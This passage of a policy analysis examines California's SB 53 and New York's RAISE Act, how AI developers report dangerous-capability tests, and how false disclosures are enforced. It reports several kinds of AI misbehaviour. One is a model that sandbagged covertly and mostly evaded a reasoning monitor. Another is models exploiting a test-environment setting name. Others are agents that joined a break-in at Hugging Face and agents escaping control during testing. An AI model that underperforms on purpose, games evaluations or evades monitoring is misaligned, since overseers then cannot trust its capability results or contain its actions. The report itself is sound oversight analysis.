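The changes came in the amendments of 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of audits among several cuts made "to address opposition concerns", but did not name who had objected to the audits. The loss of detail is more clearly linked to lobbying. In a letter on the amended bill, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked lawmakers for changing the level of detail in frameworks and for switching to summaries in transparency reports. They still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further, partly because it required developers to justify their redactions.

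The September amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this left unprotected the outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) who might be among the first to notice a misleading account of a test.

Anthropic, which was not among the bill's registered supporters in July, wrote in support of the September version. It argued that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That is too generous a reading of the working group's advice, because the public has to trust a company's disclosures, and verifying them requires someone to compare them with what the company did.

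### Why New York followed

The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Governor Hochul on 9 December 2025, more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework for their agreement, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that her approval memorandum of 19 December described the agreement. Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

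Hochul complained in the memorandum that the act was not specific enough. That is a fair criticism of parts of S6953-B, especially its ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, because the bill didn't define "unreasonable risk." But it is a poor reason for removing the testing provisions, which were more specific than their replacements. A company can more easily tell whether its records would let someone repeat a test than whether a summary is full enough.

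The simplest explanation is that New York's testing provisions were replaced by California's wording, which by then had nothing similar. Some of New York's ideas did survive the negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes, for example, that the final act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The phrase "in detail" may also have been carried over. In S6953-B it applied directly to "the testing procedure", while in the final act it applies to how a developer handles each of the ten framework topics.

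### A weaker law or none

In July, Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, defended the bill by comparing it with the existing situation, in which companies managed catastrophic risks by themselves and had no duty to tell the public how. By that standard, even the September version was progress, because it required disclosure and bound developers to their own frameworks. The fate of SB 1047 also supports this defence, since Newsom vetoed that bill, which required audits and replicable test records, and later signed SB 53, which required neither.

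Those provisions might not have led Newsom to veto SB 53. The bill was already much narrower than SB 1047, and his own working group had called for outside assessment, so he might have signed a version with audits starting in 2030. But the sponsors couldn't be sure of that in September, and after a second veto neither bill would have become law.

Critics of the compromise reply that California still trusts developers but dropped the means of verifying what they do. ARI, for example, complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The Assembly committee's descriptions also changed. In July it wrote that the published protocols would ensure "a baseline standard of safety practices". In September it promised only a baseline "of transparency for their processes" from the frameworks that replaced those protocols.

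The critics are right about what the law lost, but legislators could partly reverse the loss of California's audits. The July bill wouldn't have required an audit before 2030, so they could restore the requirement in 2028 or 2029 and still meet that date. The main effect so far is that prospective auditors lost a guaranteed future market, and audit laws from 2026 may now replace some of that demand.

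Legislators can't put off requiring test records in the same way. If a developer doesn't record how many attempts it gave a model in 2026, it can't supply the number when a law passed in 2029 requires it.

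## What developers have published about their tests

The largest developers usually publish much more about their tests than the law requires. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, has a long section on biology that gives the number of questions in each laboratory test, the scores of human experts and the result that OpenAI would treat as a warning.

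OpenAI could probably have met SB 53's requirements on biology in a few sentences. It might have written that it assessed the model under its framework, that the model exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, that it was therefore keeping its "High" capability safeguards in place, and that an outside organisation took part. Most of what a biologist would need to check that conclusion is additional detail that OpenAI chose to publish.

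### The Astra card on biology

The table shows the biology section's scores on nine details that readers need to judge a test. A "helpful-only" version of a model carries out requests that the released version would refuse.

| Detail | Disclosed? | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly | SecureBio, the outside tester, used pre-release versions; OpenAI doesn't specify which version of Astra produced its own scores |
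| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Astra could refuse questions in the laboratory tests, and OpenAI adjusted the scores for this; several harder tests also used a helpful-only version |
| Extra training for the test | Partly | The helpful-only version, but nothing on whether any version had extra training in biology |
| Tools | Partly | Listed for some of the harder tests (Python and web search, for example), but not for the laboratory tests |
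| Number of attempts | No | – |
| Computing or token budget | Partly | A note on how OpenAI estimated running costs, but no limit on tokens or time |
| Human comparison group | Yes | An expert score for all four laboratory tests, and the number of experts for three |
| Result and its uncertainty | Partly | A score for every test, but no margins of error in the text |
| Outside testers, access and time | Partly | SecureBio's name, the versions it tested and the safeguards OpenAI switched off, but not how long it had |

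The developer of the imaginary Larch 2 would have scored "partly" on the result and the outside tester, and "no" on everything else.

OpenAI's four laboratory tests measure whether a model can solve the practical problems that stop a novice from making a known biological weapon. For three of them, OpenAI set its warning level near the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it used the score from always giving the experts' most common answer.

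| Test | Questions | Human experts | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, which people normally gain only by doing the work | 60 | Number not given | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
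| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last two columns show how much the score depends on how refusals are counted. On the tacit knowledge test, the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong ones. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, well below the warning level. Counting them as correct gives 90%, and leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. If a company published only the first figure, the model would look safe on this test because the model had declined to answer.

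The number of questions also helps readers judge how precise a score is. Astra scored below the warning level only on the test with published protocols, where its adjusted score was 45.37% and the warning level was 54%. With 108 questions, the margin of error could be as much as 9 percentage points either way, so the test doesn't clearly place Astra below the warning level. This uncertainty made no difference here because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

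The same test has 108 questions, so a score of 41.36% would mean 44.67 correct answers. OpenAI must therefore have averaged several attempts or given partial credit, but it doesn't say which.

### Low scores that are hard to interpret

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could help an expert create a new kind of threat, an ability that would put the model in the higher "Critical" tier. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra stayed below the warning level on each. OpenAI calls three of these levels preliminary and difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

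In one test, the model had to predict how 411 small changes to a human protein would affect its function, after seeing the measurements for about half of them. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. The gap between the two versions of Astra is half as large as Astra's apparent gain over Sol, so readers can't tell how much of the gain is real without a margin of error. But all three scores are well below the warning level of 0.60, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion.

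Astra scored 0.0% on a protein-binding test that OpenAI was about to retire. In each question, the model had to identify which one of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The warning level was 30%. Picking a protein at random would give the right answer 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model answered or how OpenAI marked the answers more than what the model knows. OpenAI was retiring the test for a different reason, which outsiders could not have discovered from the scores alone. It found from transcripts that some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many proteins would bind, because a setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true".

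OpenAI also tested whether Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, instructions to underperform lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately gotten wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it held back in the biology tests, but it makes any low score less reassuring. SB 53 doesn't clearly require a developer to mention such a result.

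For the sandbagging test, OpenAI published the number of questions (400), the number of attempts at each (three) and 95% confidence intervals. It also gave the number of attempts in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, with five attempts at each flaw and full marks for a flaw if any attempt gave it complete control. Under the same rule, a model with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 99%. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model remembered old flaws from its training. OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts for these tests, so secrecy is unlikely to be why it left that number out of the biology section.

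OpenAI has also kept correcting the card. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. Leaving up figures it knew were wrong could have breached the ban on misleading statements.

### What outside testers had access to

SecureBio's results provide a rough check on OpenAI's. SecureBio ran what appears to be the same virology test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, leaving out refusals. OpenAI's figures come to about 60% when refusals are left out. Readers can make this comparison only because OpenAI published both of its scores and explained SecureBio's method.

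The card doesn't include how long SecureBio had to test Astra. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio itself reported that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. Eight days is long enough to run prepared question sets, but probably too short for a study in which novices attempt laboratory work.

OpenAI was more open about the limits on another outside test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. According to the card, the institute had limited time, couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and didn't directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor. Only the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose this kind of information.

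What developers publish about their tests varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessments of AI companies, finds that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. The evaluator or the company sometimes publishes more elsewhere, as SecureBio did, so someone who reads only the system card may underestimate how much work outsiders did.

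### The STREAM standard

A month before California's legislature passed SB 53, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities. They cover the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the performance of human experts and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

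STREAM measures only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a poor test. If publishing a detail would be unsafe, the developer can instead show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The public then at least knows that someone outside the company has seen the missing information.

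*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the standard to score three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, and all three then settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

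Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of them partly or fully, and none met the other seven. Individual tests did worse:

- OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least partly, for its test on published protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.
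- Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind's report was the least detailed of the three. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the company's chart, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. The expert scores gave readers a much better sense of the possible danger than the comparison with older models alone.

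The study covers only three reports, which Reed and colleagues chose because they were among the most detailed of their time. That choice probably makes the industry look better than it was. All three researchers had also helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently.

### One virology test before and after the law

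All three of those reports and the Astra card include versions of SecureBio's virology test, so readers can compare how companies reported similar tests before and after SB 53 took effect.

| | o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to choose | One correct answer | Every correct answer | One correct answer | Every correct answer |
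| Human expert score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Margin of error | No | No | Yes | Not in the text |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No | No |
| Example question | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI used a better virology test format for Astra than for o3. In its 2025 report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version that required them to pick only one correct answer. The equal scores suggested no progress in virology, but Reed and colleagues thought this easier version might have stopped distinguishing between the models. When SecureBio later made both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI used the harder version for Astra and explained how it marked the answers.

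OpenAI also became more open about its warning levels. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that the company set these levels internally, and they suggested publishing them. The Astra card gives a numerical level for every biology test, but OpenAI's legal framework still omits them.

The law probably didn't cause either change. SB 53 doesn't mention question formats or warning levels for individual tests, and both changes match recommendations from researchers. SecureBio had published its preferred method by the time the Astra card came out, and OpenAI may have adopted it. Reporting on elicitation has improved much less. The law doesn't require it either, though it would be the most useful addition.

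### Other developers' reports in 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have also published reports on models released in 2026. They, too, contain details that the law doesn't require.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card*, from September, names the company's main computer security tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI used both for Astra, but it had slightly changed its scoring and test software since its previous card, and it reports that this raised scores a little. Readers would need to know whether Anthropic used the same scoring, number of attempts and software before treating a small difference between the two companies' models as meaningful.

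Anthropic also reports that outside tests by METR were consistent with one of its risk assessments. For models acting against their developer's intentions, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security tests.

An earlier release shows why readers need to know which safeguards were on during a test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk tasks in biology and computer security. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 measures only what an ordinary user could get from it, while a test of Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

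The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August by SpaceXAI (the current trading name of xAI), states that its results come from the final deployed version unless it specifies otherwise. This removes the worry that the company tested an early version and then released a more capable one, but readers also need to know how the company counted refusals. SpaceX has since launched Grok 4.7, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

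For biology, SpaceXAI also refers readers to LatchBio, an outside firm that publishes its full methods and its scores for each model on a separate website. This could be more useful than a long system card, since the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary. However, SpaceXAI considers the risk that a model refuses legitimate biological work as serious as the risk that it helps a criminal.

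ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google DeepMind's own document, reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the higher critical capability level. A report that said only that the model was "below the critical level" would have been true, but it would have hidden how close the model was to that level.

Meta began publishing Safety & Preparedness Reports in April 2026. The first, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the evidence behind the decision to launch the model. Meta concluded only that the remaining risks were acceptable for use within its Meta AI assistant. When it later gave outside developers API access to an updated model, including the ability to use tools, it published Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. This kind of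 access can make a model more dangerous even if its knowledge of biology hasn't changed, so a new assessment was sensible.

### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute compares companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, while xAI did not.

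Six of the indicators concern risk assessment, including tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials with human participants and testing by outsiders before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for this group, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The reviewers criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could automate AI research and having no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

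These grades measure disclosure less precisely than the STREAM scores do, because they combine how well a company tests with how much it tells the public, and each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. A company that tested thoroughly but published little could get the same grade as one that described weak tests in full. The evidence also predates the reports on Astra, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.1, so the grade for xAI may not reflect its latest practice.

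Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects, including training data, and awards points for specific disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on an indicator that requires developers to name the five largest sources of user data in a model's training. The entry quotes a general passage about the content that users may provide. A regulator could apply the same rule to safety tests and give a developer no credit for answering "we used automated evaluations" when asked which evaluations it used.

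*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format that combines a developer's report, data from individual test runs and a description of the test. If companies adopted it, readers could check whether two ExploitBench scores came from comparable conditions without searching through two long documents. However, the format allows developers to leave fields empty.

None of these projects measures compliance with SB 53. A company could score badly on all of them and still comply.

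### Late and missing reports

In 2025 two large developers released major models without safety reports. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and had still not published the model card on 9 April, according to Fortune (2025). Critics said this broke public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, about three months after the launch.

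xAI did the same in July, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described on the 17th of that month. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, nearly five weeks later. Customers had been using the model in the meantime, without knowing what the company had found about its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Both companies had broken an industry custom, and critics could do little except complain. Under SB 53, a large developer that published its report on a covered model five weeks after release would be breaking the law, even if the report was excellent. This may be the clearest difference the law has made, because a missed deadline is much easier to prove than an inadequate summary.

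### What the law changed

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included Naver, G42 and Cohere, which are based outside the United States. METR first compared such policies in August 2024, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 can't have prompted the first ones.

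At least some companies also published detailed reports on individual models, including test conditions, before any US law required a report. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of companies' disclosures from that July, lists 16 pages of biological testing in an Anthropic system card. The institute's November edition describes another card that covered 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and listed the tools the model could use.

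SB 53's influence is easier to see at companies with weaker disclosure habits. xAI dated its revised framework 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company had already published a card for Grok 4 in 2025, but the law gave it a strong reason to continue.

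Meta may be the best example of a company that changed because of the law. In April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta described its Safety & Preparedness Reports as new and added a section to its framework on loss of control, which the statute also covers. The timing and content both fit, but Meta's own explanation was that its protections had to keep pace as its AI became more capable.

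European rules make it harder to tell how much of this disclosure is due to the American laws. The Future of Life Institute credits the leading developers with fuller frameworks, which appeared as both American and European deadlines approached. xAI's card for Grok 4 mentions customers in the EU and is dated less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A company that has to prepare a safety report for European regulators can adapt it for California with little extra work.

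But European rules are a weaker explanation for why companies publish their results. The EU's AI Act requires similar disclosures to regulators, whereas California requires publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). European rules may therefore have led companies to run tests and write them up, while SB 53 or the companies' own habits may have led them to publish the results. The two effects are hard to separate because the same companies face both sets of rules.

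Sources disagree about whether developers' reports are getting better or worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting over time, while Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Both could be right if some companies improved while others fell behind. In the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. SB 53 took effect between those editions and almost certainly covers both companies. Their movement in opposite directions suggests that the law was not the main influence on the quality of their safety work.

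## How false or missing disclosures are caught and punished

Both laws penalise a large frontier developer for the same four failures:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or producing one that doesn't comply
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or how it follows its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
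- failing to comply with its own framework

A developer with weak tests breaks the law only if it also misdescribes them, leaves required information out of a document, or fails to run the better tests it promised in its framework.

### The exception for good faith

A false statement is not a violation if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might report that its model failed every task in a hacking test, then learn that a software fault had cut the model off from its tools. If the testers had made the usual checks and seen nothing odd, the exception probably protects the developer. If an engineer had warned that the scores looked wrong and managers published them anyway, the statement probably wasn't reasonable, even if they believed it.

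It is harder to judge what is reasonable without an agreed standard for drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. A company that gave its model one attempt at each task can cite others that did the same.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that forgets a promised test has breached its framework even if the mistake was honest, and a report delayed by a website fault is still late. Good faith may still reduce the penalty, because both laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

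### The size of the penalties

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut it from $10 million in the final amendments, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, just enough to qualify as large, takes in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. One with $50 billion does so in under eleven minutes. If such a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught skipping a test, its expected penalty in California would be at most $100,000, probably much less than the cost of delaying a major launch by a day. A lawsuit would also bring legal fees and damage customers' trust, and could expose the company's internal emails in court. Those consequences may deter it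 more than the penalty does.

The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which neither law explains. If a developer repeats a misleading claim in a system card, a blog post and a press release, a court could count one violation or three. Three violations would cost up to $3 million in California. In New York they could cost up to $7 million if the court treated the second and third as "subsequent" violations even though no one had penalised the first. A developer that publishes the same false report for both states could have to pay penalties in each.

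Only the two attorneys general can sue for these penalties. A competitor, customer or researcher who spots a false statement can complain to them but can't collect the penalty. New York's act also says that it creates no private right to sue.

The penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers, although these developers must also provide reports and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller company could lie about whether its model helps people make weapons and face no penalty under either act. California's attorney general might sue under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, and a court might allow this because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

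### Registration in New York

New York has a separate penalty for failing to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The developer must also pay its share of the state's costs of administering the act.

The statement is mostly about ownership. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, along with anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The act doesn't require the statement to include any information about safety tests.

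A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the costs. DIGIT can impose this after notice and a hearing, without going to court. The attorney general could probably also sue for up to $1 million, since the statement is a document that the act requires developers to send and, under the bill published by the New York State Senate, the daily penalty is "in addition to any other penalty".

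### Three ways to report a weak test

Suppose the developer of Larch 2 tested the model's hacking ability badly, giving it one attempt at each of 20 tasks, with no tools and with its refusals switched on, and the model solved one. Whether the developer broke the law would depend on what it wrote about the test and what it had promised.

A developer's report might openly describe weak testing: "We gave the released model one attempt at each of 20 tasks, without tools. It solved one. A determined attacker could probably do better." This is probably lawful in both states if the developer's framework promised only "automated evaluations". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Anyone who reads the report can see the weakness, but the attorney general can't do much about it.

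It might instead write, "Rigorous testing by our security experts showed that Larch 2 cannot carry out serious cyberattacks." This is probably a violation, because one attempt without tools can't support that conclusion. The developer would reply that "rigorous" is an opinion and that its staff believed the claim. The attorney general would then want evidence of what the staff knew, such as an email in which a tester asked for more attempts and was refused.

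Outsiders would struggle to prove that case. A researcher might give the released model tools and ten attempts, and see it solve 12 of 20 similar tasks. That would cast doubt on the report, but the developer could say the researcher had used better methods than anyone had at launch. To prove the case, someone would have to reveal how the company ran its own test.

In a third version, the developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for hacking ability, but the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. This is the clearest violation because the attorney general needs to prove only that the promise applied and that the test didn't happen. If the transparency report says that no third party took part, a careful reader could quickly notice the breach. If it says that "an outside organisation took part", meaning a different laboratory that tested the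 model on biology, readers could easily miss it. Employees and the laboratory that never received the model would be the most likely to know.

A vaguer sentence, such as "we assessed cyber risk using automated evaluations", would draw less criticism than a frank one and carry less legal risk than a boastful one.

### Reports from employees

SB 53 protects some employees who report their company. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about either of two things:

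- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53's rules for developers

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows one of these, and doesn't have to be right. An employee who reports a misleading account of a test is reporting a violation, even if nobody has been hurt. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, is broader than San Francisco Public Press described. The outlet reported that late amendments limited protection to reports of four types of critical safety incident, most of which require an injury or death to have happened already.

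The limit on who is covered is more serious. The person who ran Larch 2's hacking test would probably be covered, but a colleague in marketing who saw "one attempt" changed to "rigorous testing" probably wouldn't be.

That colleague would still have some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblowing law. It covers employees in every industry who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The narrow definition therefore matters most when something is dangerous but legal. If the frank version of the Larch 2 report was lawful, an engineer outside the safety team who still thought the model was dangerous might have no violation to report and so no protection.

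SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The employee can recover legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and expects long and expensive litigation over what employees can win. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or outside researchers among the people an employee may safely tell.

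The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general law. The Institute for Law & AI describes that law as broader than California's general protections, so the omission may matter less than it seems.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish each year anonymised information about covered employees' reports. The first publication should show whether anyone has used the new protections.

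### What outsiders and state staff can see

Outside researchers can compare a developer's framework with its reports and test the models it has released. But they can't see the developer's in-house tests, and they usually can't test a version of a model with its refusals removed unless the model's weights are public.

The victim of an incident sometimes learns of it before the developer does. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Both states' reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring may owe its report later than one with good monitoring, or may never owe one.

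An attorney general's first reason to suspect a false statement will usually have to come from an employee, a researcher or the press, because neither act requires officials to compare a transparency report with the records of the tests behind it. In California, OES receives incident reports and internal-use summaries through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. It must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public.

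### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had read OpenAI's published documents. In February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the group accused the company of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

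OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Proxy tests and OpenAI's own experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, though the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range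 autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The dispute is mainly about what the framework required. If it required the safeguards for every High model, the good-faith exception couldn't excuse the missing safeguards, because it covers only statements. OpenAI could still use the exception to defend its claim that it had complied. Explaining the requirement in a safety report may not have helped either. OpenAI had to amend the framework itself under the 30-day rule if the explanation changed the requirement, but not if it only clarified it.

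Nolan mentions possible fines in the millions, but a single violation carries at most $1 million, so the state would have to prove several violations to impose fines that large. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said at the time that it couldn't comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that there was one. California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty over the release.

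A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. OpenAI has had a separate legal framework since May 2026, so it could argue that breaking a rule found only in the Preparedness Framework doesn't violate the document that SB 53 makes binding.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

Jonathan Snow of OES said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, and it looked like the kind of event that the law was meant to bring to light. But most parts of the definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none was reported.

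The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, fits more closely. It excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to test hacking. The state would still have needed to show that the model deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

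California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and sued the company in mid-November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. Both allegations resemble failures that SB 53 punishes, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim.

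The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, while the complaint also seeks court orders, which could change how OpenAI runs its tests. Under SB 53, the state would also have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which a general claim about misleading the public would not require.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53's public documents did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but if they are true, even a subpoena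 can be a slow way to find out how a company ran its tests. After the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed better "monitoring during internal testing", KQED reported.

Attorneys general from fifteen other states, none of which had a law like SB 53, told OpenAI in a letter of 3 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks, and to preserve its records, including everything related to its use of the ExploitGym hacking test on any model. The preservation request covers test records that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires a developer to keep.

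### New York's enforcement unit

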